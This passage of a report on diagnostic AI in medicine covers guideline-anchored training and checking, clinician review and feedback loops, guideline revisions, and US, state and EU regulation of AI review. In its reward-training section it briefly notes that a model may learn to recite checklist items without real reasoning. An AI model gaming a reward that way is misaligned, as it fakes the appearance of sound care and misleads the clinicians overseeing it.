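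Another method rewards the model for good answers. People or another AI compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to write answers that score highly. Palepu and colleagues trained the part of AMIE that talks to patients this way, using preferences about its replies and its management advice. A developer could tie the reward more closely to a guideline by giving the grader a checklist. For the man with jaundice, an answer might earn a point for requesting the CT scan and lose one for draining the duct first.

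This training makes the model more likely to follow the guideline, but can't guarantee that it will in any particular case. It also gives the reviewer no guideline passage to check, and the model may learn to mention everything on the checklist without reasoning about the patient. When the guideline changes, the developer has to retrain the model.

Baichuan-M3 is a medical model based on Qwen3-235B, with further training on clinical decision-making. It made more correct decisions than Qwen when it had to ask questions, but fewer when it was given the whole case, and it strayed slightly further from the guideline in both tests. Chen and colleagues think its training may not have suited a test that requires working from a supplied guideline. These results aren't direct evidence against guideline-based rewards, because Baichuan-M3's training had wider aims.

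### A separate check on the output

A hospital could leave the diagnostic AI unchanged and use separate software to compare each output with the guideline before anyone acts on it. The case continues as usual if the two agree, but if they conflict, the software sends it to a clinician with the relevant recommendation attached. For the man with jaundice, the software would flag the AI's plan if it scheduled drainage but no scan.

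A coded checker would catch every conflict its rules cover if the patient's facts were correct and complete. Today's automatic translations seem to fall well short of that, judging by the figures from Gupta and colleagues. For every 100 recommendations that applied to a group of patients, their program would identify about 77 and add about 9 that didn't apply. Used as a checker, it would miss many conflicts and flag some false ones. Careful hand-written rules for a few dangerous situations would probably work better than trying to cover the whole guideline.

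A language model can check cases that nobody has written a rule for. Lewis and colleagues note that Penda's AI Consult, which checks clinicians rather than another AI, works partly from summaries of the relevant guidelines. *Enhancing Predictive Modeling for Respiratory Support with LLM-Driven Guideline Adherence* describes something closer to a check on AI, pairing a model that makes predictions about breathing support in intensive care with a language model that applies guidelines to the output. In a review of 20 patients' charts, the language model's explanations contained errors or omissions in six cases, three of them clinically significant, so a clinician would need to check its output too.

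No study here measures how many wrong AI diagnoses a separate guideline check would stop. The closest evidence compares how language models and people grade adherence to guidelines. In Tan's study, the automated grader agreed substantially with clinicians, and in Chen's study, the pathway scores matched people's choice between two answers 90% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from tidy test cases. A checker in a hospital would work from incomplete notes, often the same ones that led the diagnostic AI to a wrong diagnosis.

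### How far guidelines can serve as the safeguard

Guidelines make an AI's diagnosis easier to review. A GP who gets an unexplained diagnosis has to judge whether it is right. If the AI cites a recommendation, the GP can check whether the recommendation exists, whether the patient meets its criteria and whether the AI followed it. Clinicians can also settle some disagreements by consulting the guideline. Palepu and colleagues cite research that links guideline use to better care, and note that a clinic in a poorer country could replace NICE's documents with World Health Organization guidelines that suit its resources.

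But this works only once somebody has described the problem correctly. A guideline can specify what to do about a nodule on a chest X-ray, but it can't show whether a pale spot is a nodule. If the AI makes the wrong diagnosis and then follows the guideline for that disease, a check for guideline adherence won't catch the error.

Guidelines also fit some patients poorly. Most cover one condition, but an older patient may have heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease. A drug that one guideline recommends may be risky according to another. AMIE can read the guidelines for all three conditions together, but no committee has approved the compromise it produces. Rare diseases may have no guideline. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) introduces a test for these cases in which models look up published case reports, which are much weaker evidence than guidelines.

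Professional bodies can also disagree. A clinic blood pressure reading of 134/82 counts as high under the main US guideline, which sets the limit at 130/80, but not under NICE's, which sets it at 140/90. An AI that retrieves both has to choose between them, and one that retrieves only the US guideline may give a British patient a diagnosis that their own doctor would not make. The hospital can prevent this by deciding in advance which guidelines the system may use.

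The hardest problem is how to handle doctors who depart from a guideline for a good reason. Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians do this more often than novices. If software treats every departure as an error, it will send many sound decisions back for review and pressure clinicians to conform, particularly if they expect a court to compare their decisions with the guideline. But if it ignores departures, the guideline no longer protects anyone.

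The grades allow a compromise between the two. A checker could hold back any output that conflicts with a "shall", show a note for a "should" and show nothing for a "may". A clinician or AI system that departs from a strong recommendation could then record the reason, as the physicians and AMIE had to do in Google's trial. A reviewer can judge a reason such as "allergic to the contrast dye" in a few seconds. If many clinicians give the same reason, the guideline or the way the software applies it may be at fault.

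## How corrections and revised guidelines change the next version

When a clinician overrides an AI output and records the reason, the correction helps that patient, but it helps later patients only if the maker hears about it and changes the software. Makers often freeze a diagnostic model before releasing it and replace it with a new version later, so the model doesn't learn from corrections by itself.

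### From a missed cancer to a new version

Suppose software classifies a smoker's chest X-ray as normal and the radiologist agrees. Five months later the patient goes back to the GP, still coughing, and a CT scan and biopsy show lung cancer.

The hospital can learn from this case only if it kept the image, the AI's original output and the software version. It also needs the radiologist's decision and the reason for it, which may not be recorded, especially when the radiologist changed nothing. Someone then has to link the biopsy result to the earlier X-ray, which may be at a different hospital.

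Next, experts reread the X-ray to decide whether the software made an avoidable mistake. The X-ray should be mixed in with others, and the experts shouldn't know which patients had cancer, because a faint nodule is much easier to find once the reader knows it is there. If they can't find the nodule, there may have been nothing for the software to detect, and training it to flag such images would mostly produce false alarms.

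Disagreements between clinicians and an automated judge are also worth keeping. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on AI for hospital inpatients, produces a report on these cases that includes the clinicians' reasons and the exact criteria in dispute. The report separates senior doctors' judgements from junior doctors'.

If the experts can see the nodule the software missed, the developers add the X-ray to the training data, along with as many similar cases as they can find. They may not need to retrain the model if it scored the nodule just below the cut-off for a flag. Lowering the cut-off would fix this case, but it would also add false alarms among other patients. The developers then test the new version on fresh cases and on old ones that the previous version got right, because a model that has learned to find fainter nodules may also have started to flag the shadows of nipples.

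*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes how hospitals usually release a new version. They log the change, test the new version before release and again on site, then give it to a small group of users and watch it closely before giving it to everyone. They also agree in advance on what would make them go back to the old version.

### Freezing the AI's first answer

Many systems overwrite the AI's answer when a clinician edits it, which erases the record of what the clinician changed. Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots*, tested a way to keep both versions. A language model that can interpret images looks at a photograph of a skin problem and writes a report with a leading diagnosis and some alternatives. The system locks this report, called the "immutable inference snapshot". A physician then confirms,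 removes, adds or refines diagnoses, and the system saves the result as a second report.

The researchers compared the two reports for 21 cases.

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The leading diagnosis is identical | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| Similar wording | The leading diagnoses have similar wording | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| Changed order | One report's leading diagnosis is an alternative in the other | 5 of 21 (23.8%) |
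| Any overlap | The reports share at least one diagnosis, in any position | 21 of 21 (100%) |

The third measure is useful to a developer. If the physician moves a lower-ranked disease to first place, the model listed the right disease but gave it too little weight. If the physician adds a disease that the model did not list, the model may need different training data.

The perfect score for overlap means much less. Suppose the AI put melanoma first and a harmless mole second, and the physician kept only the mole. The two reports would count as agreeing, although melanoma calls for an urgent referral and a harmless mole for reassurance. Overlap was also likely because the physicians edited the AI's list instead of writing their own, so every diagnosis they kept counted as shared.

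Only one of two physicians reviewed each case. One kept the AI's leading diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in 2 of 5, a difference that could reflect the physicians or the cases. The paper is also inconsistent, because these cases total 21 but in places it gives 19 pairs of reports and a changed order in 36.8%. Most importantly, Panagoulias and colleagues compared the AI with a physician, so their figures measure how much the physicians changed, not whether the changes were right.

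### Why a sign-off is a poor training label

To train a diagnostic model, developers need each case labeled with the answer the model should give. Hospitals produce thousands of signed reports a week, and using them as labels costs almost nothing. But a clinician may let an output through for several reasons, and the signature doesn't show which one applied.

The record looks the same whether the clinician read the image carefully, glanced at it or, in a system that counts no reply as approval, never opened the message.

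Edits are also ambiguous, since radiologists probably change some of the wording in AI drafts only for style. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) shows how much a report can change while keeping the same clinical meaning. The researchers used software to rewrite radiologists' reports with a different structure, different terms or more detail, and a language model to check that the meaning stayed the same. A developer who counted every changed word as a correction would teach the model one radiologist's habits, which the next radiologist would have to edit out.

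An override may also have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A doctor might reject a recommended scan because the patient doesn't want it. If the AI was right about the disease, a developer who labels its answer as wrong would make the model worse. Developers can avoid this mistake if doctors record a short reason for each override.

A correct diagnosis may take months to establish. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) included 300 patients with diseases that inflame or scar the lungs. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, and surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of patients. A report signed on the day of the CT scan would have been a much less reliable label than the final diagnosis.

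A sign-off still has some value if the developer treats it as one clinician's opinion. A better record would separate the clinician's diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, the diagnosis they signed off on, what the patient turned out to have, and how doctors established it.

### What referring and treating clinicians can feed back

Referring clinicians can supply context that explains an error. A GP may know that a patient's cough began soon after they started a new blood pressure tablet, or that a "new" shadow had already appeared on an X-ray taken in another country. GPs also find out when follow-up fails, because they see the patients who never went for their CT scan and those who come back ill after a clear result.

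Treating clinicians can supply firmer evidence about the disease itself. A biopsy can confirm cancer, and a surgeon can see whether the appendix was inflamed. Response to treatment is weaker evidence, because a chest infection that clears up after antibiotics might have cleared up without them.

Biopsies are the best labels for retraining, but they come mostly from patients whom the AI or a clinician has already flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, if only those flagged by the software had a definitive test, clinicians would report 90 true positives and 990 false positives but none of the 10 missed cases. The software would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. A model retrained on this feedback would learn to raise fewer false alarms but would learn nothing about the cases it misses.

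The referring clinicians are likely to hear about those 10 patients first, but they usually have no simple way to tell the developer. A "this patient came back" button in the GP's record system might be more useful to developers than another thousand signed reports, though it would miss patients who go to a different doctor.

### When software learns from decisions it influenced

A model can reinforce its own errors if clinicians see its output and developers use the clinicians' decisions as labels to train the next version. In the same example, suppose the reviewing clinician corrects 6 of the 10 missed cases and wrongly rejects 4.5 of the 90 correct findings. The signed records then list 8.5 people with the disease as healthy, including four whom the software missed and the clinician agreed were healthy. The next version learns to classify similar patients as healthy and may miss them with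 greater confidence.

Testing against sign-offs would hide the problem. Counting only the patients who really have the disease, the records would contain 91.5 positives, of which the software had flagged 85.5:

85.5 ÷ 91.5 ≈ 93%

When the software is measured against clinicians' final diagnoses, it appears more sensitive if they check it less carefully. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 cases, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If the clinician corrected only 2 of the 10 misses, the measured sensitivity would be 98%, and if the clinician approved everything, it would be 100%.

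A related problem arises even when the labels are accurate, because treatment changes what happens to patients. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US hospital systems. They assumed that doctors acted on some of a model's warnings and prevented some deaths. The records then contained very ill patients who had survived, so a model retrained on them underestimated the danger of signs of severe illness. After a single retraining, the specificity of the model for predicting death fell by 9% to 39%. Using one model also worsened another that researchers built later from the same hospital's records.

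The size of the loss depended on how often doctors followed the warnings and how well their treatment worked, and the researchers had to assume both. They also studied predictions from tables of patient data, so the figures don't carry over to X-rays or conversations. But the study shows that a hospital can't assume newer data will produce a better model.

Developers can reduce both effects if the hospital records whether the clinician saw the AI's output before deciding and what treatment followed. They can then give more weight to independent readings and biopsy results. A hospital could also hide the output for a small random share of patients, as Penda did in its trials, to get some labels the software hasn't influenced. Hiding it is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the AI helps. If hiding it would put patients at risk, an independent second reading is a safer source of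 labels.

### A new threshold for high blood pressure

A revised guideline can change the correct diagnosis even when the software and the patient stay the same. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure (hypertension) from 140/90 to 130/80. Reaching either number is enough for a diagnosis. A patient who averaged 134/82 didn't have hypertension that October but had stage 1 hypertension by December.

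*Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Muntner et al., 2018) estimated that the guideline raised the share of US adults classified as having hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. The share recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%, because most of the newly classified adults were supposed to start with diet and exercise.

Consider software that searches medical records for undiagnosed hypertension. Its developers would have to change several things:

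- **Training labels.** If the records contain the readings, a short program can relabel every patient. If they contain only "no hypertension", nobody can tell a patient with 118/74 from one with 138/88.
- **Test sets.** Software that applied the old rule perfectly would now find only 31.9 of every 45.6 people with hypertension, so its sensitivity would fall from 100% to 70% overnight.
- **Alerts.** The new rule adds about 137 diagnoses per 1,000 adults but only about 19 recommendations for drugs. An alert that says "hypertension: start treatment" would push many people towards tablets that the guideline doesn't recommend for them.
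- **Cut-offs.** A model that estimates the chance of hypertension from age, weight and other data needs a new cut-off, because the condition it predicts has become more common.

Other software may also depend on the diagnosis, such as a stroke-prediction model that uses "has hypertension" as an input. Since 2017, that entry has covered many people with milder disease, so a model trained on older records will tend to overestimate their risk.

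Doctors also didn't all adopt the 2017 guideline at once. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse it, so two US doctors could sign different diagnoses for the same reading while each followed a professional body. A model trained on their mixed records would learn a threshold that no guideline recommends. Each label therefore needs to include its date and the guideline used.

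The next US revision, in 2025, kept the 130/80 threshold for diagnosing hypertension but introduced a different calculator for deciding which patients with stage 1 hypertension should start drugs immediately, so software that recommended treatment needed an update.

Bodies elsewhere kept the higher threshold. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline still defines hypertension as 140/90 or higher, but adds an "elevated" category that starts at 120/70. NICE uses the same 140/90 threshold in the clinic and asks for an average of at least 135/85 at home or on a portable monitor to confirm the diagnosis. A company that sells the same software in the United States and Britain therefore needs a separate set of correct answers for each country.

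### What a maker can change without a new review

In the US, a maker ordinarily needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan provides an exception. The maker describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make them later without applying again. Congress added these plans to the U.S. Code in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An FDA presentation describes the plans as optional.

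A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks. In the December 2024 edition, FDA staff also ask how the maker will track misdiagnoses that don't count as reportable injuries, when it would return to an earlier version, and whether it will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell them if the result differs. A different result could matter a good deal to someone the software had cleared.

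Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, has already changed under such a plan. The software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but if any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The plan required version 2 to meet the original accuracy targets and to perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

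Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and raised 26 false alarms, compared with 34 and 29 for version 1. These differences could be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. At least one author was affiliated with the maker.

Comparing each update with the authorised version is a valuable safeguard, because if each one only had to come within 10 points of the one before, three updates could lower sensitivity by nearly 30 points without failing a test. Reusing the same 300 patients is riskier, because developers may gradually learn what works for those patients. The update didn't come from clinicians' corrections, since IMVARIA trained the new part of the model on the same group of patients as version 1. The update is therefore good evidence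 that a maker can change a diagnostic AI under a plan, but it doesn't test the cycle of correction and retraining.

A change made under one of these plans has to stay within the device's intended use, and the maker has to describe it specifically enough to test. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker must carry out the change exactly as the plan prescribes. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The guidance allows makers to propose automatic updates, but Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that adapts by itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that covers the 2025 edition, cautions that a plan doesn't give makers blanket permission to let a model learn autonomously or to replace it freely.

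In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company has a plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but finds that it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new application, even though the plan included the retraining. A guideline that lowers the blood pressure threshold for hypertension also changes the reference standard, because it changes which patients count as having the disease.

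Applying these limits to a revised guideline takes some judgement. The likely results are as follows.

| What the revised guideline recommends | Could the update fit an authorised plan? |
|---|---|
| Accepting readings from another make of monitor | Yes, if the plan covers new sources of the same kind of data |
| Taking the patient's age into account | Possibly, if the plan lists age as a new input |
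| Diagnosing more carefully in a group the device already covers, such as older adults | Yes, if the plan provides for retraining on that group |
| Diagnosing hypertension at 130/80 instead of 140/90 | Probably not, unless the plan named the new threshold and a way to test it |
| Predicting who will develop hypertension | No, because the device would make a new claim |
| Letting patients use the software without a clinician | No, because the device would have new users and new risks |

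The hypertension threshold is the hardest of these to classify. A maker that expected the 2017 revision could have written a plan for several possible thresholds and tested each one. But it would have had to guess which thresholds to include, and the FDA might still have decided that diagnosing so many more people went beyond the device's authorised use.

European makers face a similar difficulty. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker defined the change in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. A proposed reform of EU device law would introduce change control plans in Europe too. They would cover only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, and few makers can foresee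 what a guideline committee will decide.

A new application takes time, so clinicians may adopt a revised guideline months before the software is updated. Until then, they will override outputs that were correct under the old guideline. The hospital should tell them which version of the guideline the software follows, and developers should separate those overrides from corrections of real mistakes before they train the next version.

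## What regulators require of the reviewing clinician

Most laws on medical AI put duties on the company that makes the software or the hospital that uses it. Few require a clinician to check a particular output, and those that do rarely specify whether the reviewer should be the clinician who refers the patient, the one who reports the test or the one who treats the disease. The rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are summarized below.

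| Rules | Must a clinician review each output? | Which clinician? | What must they be able to see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support outside device regulation | No, but the maker must intend to make review possible | Any licensed, registered or certified health professional | The basis for each recommendation |
| US medical devices | Only if the device's intended use calls for it | Whoever the intended use names | Depends on the device and its labelling |
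| Texas law on AI diagnosis | Yes, for records the AI creates | The practitioner using the AI | The records |
| EU AI Act | No, but people must be able to oversee the system | Anyone with the competence, training and authority | Enough to interpret, reject or reverse the output |
| UK law | Not because of the AI, but each X-ray or CT scan needs a person's evaluation | A trained person whom the employer has authorised | No list specific to AI |

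### The US test of independent review

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
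2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they make a decision about a patient.

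The first condition keeps software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of moles within device regulation, even if a clinician checks its output carefully. The exemption applies mostly to software that works from notes and single test results. For example, one blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

The fourth condition is the closest federal device law comes to requiring a clinician's review. However, it covers only what the maker intends and provides, and doesn't require doctors to read the explanation or hospitals to give them time to do so.

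The FDA counts doctors, nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists, technologists and many others as health care professionals, so a GP and a cancer surgeon qualify equally. But the maker must state which professionals the software is for and give them information they can understand. An explanation that is good enough for a cardiologist may therefore fail the FDA's test if the maker sells the same software to nurses.

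The FDA recommends that makers tell the clinician what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, what data it needs, and how good those data have to be. Makers should also explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, in enough detail for the clinician to judge whether the test patients resembled their own. For each patient, the software should provide relevant information, including any data that were missing or looked wrong. It should also identify its sources, such as a guideline and its date or version, which would help a doctor notice advice based on an outdated blood pressure threshold. The guidance isn't binding, so makers can satisfy the statute in other ways.

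The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says urgency makes worse. A tool that suggests diagnoses for a persistent rash could be exempt, while a similar tool for sudden chest pain would be a device.

The FDA doesn't examine exempt software before doctors use it, so the clinician's review may be the main check on it. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled many of the physicians even though they had time and training. One argument for the exemption is that a doctor can compare a recommendation with a published guideline much more easily than they can work out why software marked part of an image. This argument is strongest for software that applies a known rule, and weaker for a language model, because the reasons it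 gives may not be what produced its answer.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. The law firm Covington reviewed the first version in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and didn't consider it a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

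Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, decision support software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation, even if only one made medical sense. The main change is that the FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements for software that gives a single option, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency gives pairs of examples to show where this policy stops applying.

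| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if the software... | It does if the software... |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a diagnosis from a radiologist's own findings, for a professional to revise and finalise | Analyses the image itself |
| Suggests the likely diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
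| Recommends a care pathway for long-term low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

Cognita CXR and First Read interpret the X-ray to draft a report, so they remain medical devices even though a radiologist edits the draft. Software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary and a suggested diagnosis may avoid device requirements.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute. It still regards software that gives one specific answer as a device, but chooses not to enforce the rules in these cases. It could change that policy without a new law. The guidance also doesn't explain how a maker should decide that only one answer is appropriate. A maker that gets this wrong would show the clinician one diagnosis and no alternatives. But that isn't necessarily worse for the reviewer, since the radiologists in the experiment by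 Spitzer and colleagues did worse with a list of five diagnoses.

In a smaller change, the FDA moved the rule on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. It still hasn't defined "time-critical", and Covington expects the rule to have the same effect as before. The firm notes that the January 6 guidance doesn't address how chatbots for clinicians could meet the conditions. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients directly can't use it.

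### Devices and the people who use them

When AI is a medical device, its intended use determines whether a clinician must review its output. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist's interpretation, so no clinician has to confirm that diagnosis. The maker of a tool that drafts radiology reports can instead specify that a radiologist reviews and signs each one, and would then need evidence that the tool is safe when radiologists use it that way.

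Other laws may require a particular clinician for a particular test. US federal mammography rules, for instance, require a qualified interpreting physician to read the images. Unless those rules changed, US screening centres couldn't let software clear mammograms alone, a scenario the German researchers in PRAIM modelled. This is one of the few areas where the law clearly specifies which specialist must report the test, and it does so because of the test rather than the AI.

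### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. According to the agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out even proposed expectations for the evidence that manufacturers should submit.

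The paper places each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. These are close to Liu and Liu's levels, but the FDA would also weigh the possible harm.

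*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk is ranked. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department ranks as high-risk, although the software only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also judge conversations over several turns, because a chat can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do.

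Lenz compares the grid to a standard method for assessing medical device risk, which considers how likely harm is and how severe it would be. In her view, harm from a wrong output becomes more likely as software becomes more autonomous, because there is less oversight. That assumes the person overseeing the software catches more errors than they add. This assumption failed in the earlier calculation for 10,000 patients, where a treating clinician who saw only positive results left more cancers undetected than the software did alone. The harm axis can't correct for this, so the FDA would need evidence about the clinician and the software together.

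The paper also comes closer than the decision support guidance to addressing which clinician should review. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the FDA is asking about functions used by generalists rather than specialists. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk, because patients may be less able to judge a wrong answer. If the FDA adopted this approach, a maker that wanted GPs to use software designed for dermatologists might need more evidence. The agency would still be assessing the software's risk with a given user, not deciding who has to sign off.

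### Testing AI somewhat like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment that borrows from how doctors qualify, since they aren't tested on every case they might meet. Makers couldn't test a device on every question a patient might type into a chat, so they would test the finished device on a range of skills, then check how it performs under more realistic conditions.

Innolitics lists ten elements of the first stage. Several address weaknesses that make a clinician's review harder:

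- **Gathering information.** Testers would look for missing follow-up questions and for a diagnosis reached too soon, which a g-AMIE overseer could hardly detect from the transcript.
- **Calibration.** False confidence, a weakness of AMIE's in the Boston clinic, would count as a safety failure.
- **Communication.** Testers would examine whether the device's wording encourages automation bias.
- **Acting safely.** Software that carries out several steps would have to stop for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

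The FDA describes five methods for the second stage. A maker could run the device on past patients' data, run it silently in a working clinic, use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study, which lower-risk devices might not need. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with an average clinician. Passing the comparison with an average clinician would mean less to a hospital whose specialists are much better than average.

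After a device goes on sale, makers could repeat the tests, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The FDA asks whether this monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before authorisation. The Innolitics article strongly favours this approach, which its author recalls proposing at an FDA meeting in 2024, but the firm sells regulatory and engineering services to makers. Lenz is more sceptical because the FDA has endorsed a similar approach for other devices but has been reluctant to apply it.

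How much uncertainty such a sample could remove depends on its size. If clinicians reviewed 300 randomly chosen cases and found no serious error, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

To rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding a serious error, and they would have to recognise every serious error they saw. They would need to repeat the review after a major update, including one made by an outside supplier of the underlying language model.

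Formal rules could be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. However, the director of the FDA's digital health centre told STAT that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

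Lawyers and consultants also disagree about whether the FDA has the power to do all this. Lenz thinks that the proposed testing before authorisation fits existing processes but that the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

### Providers and industry answer the FDA

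The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Commenters gave conflicting advice, including on how much responsibility should fall on clinicians.

Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This fits the evidence that a doctor who sees one case at a time can't easily tell an ordinary mistake from a faulty product. Providers also have an interest in the argument, because responsibility that a maker accepts may not fall on a doctor or hospital.

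The main industry comment available is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them to set expectations for evidence, not to create a new device classification. It also asks for clear criteria and worked examples, since two makers could otherwise place similar products in different parts of the grid. It wants those criteria to weigh the harm from needless referrals as well as from missed emergencies, and the FDA's paper treats both as safety concerns. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories rather than the risks.

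The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before clinical action, and how qualified that person is. In its example, a tool that suggests topics for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a drug immediately. That seems right if the clinician reviews the suggestions, but some clinicians in the Boston study of AMIE had no chance to read the material before the appointment. If the FDA accepted less evidence because a device had a reviewer, it would need to know how often the reviewer opened the case and how many errors they caught.

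The Chamber also objects to the idea of general "competency". It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and have makers state where the device is unreliable. This could help reviewers see which answers need the most attention.

The dispute over responsibility began before this paper. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA earlier asked about monitoring AI devices, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. Al-Faruque (2025) describes a similar split in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. The industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to authorisation.

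### State laws that require a review

States regulate the practice of medicine, so they can give clinicians duties that the FDA doesn't. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI for diagnosis.

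Texas requires a review by the practitioner who uses the software, who could be the referring GP, the radiologist or the treating surgeon. But the duty covers records, so a doctor could confirm that a note accurately describes the AI's diagnosis without forming an independent opinion about the disease. The law is also written for practitioners who use AI, so it gives little guidance about software that patients use on their own.

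California encourages review without always requiring it. Under Assembly Bill 3030, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. They don't need the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic using a system like g-AMIE could rely on this exception, because a physician approves each message before the patient receives it.

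Some state laws are stricter about who decides, but they cover tasks other than diagnosis. California's Senate Bill 1120 prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary, and reserves that decision for a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved. The Texas law on diagnosis doesn't explicitly require the reviewer's expertise to match the case. Illinois prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

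### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk AI if device law requires approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body. This covers most diagnostic AI, because the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in Class IIa or higher, and those classes require this approval.

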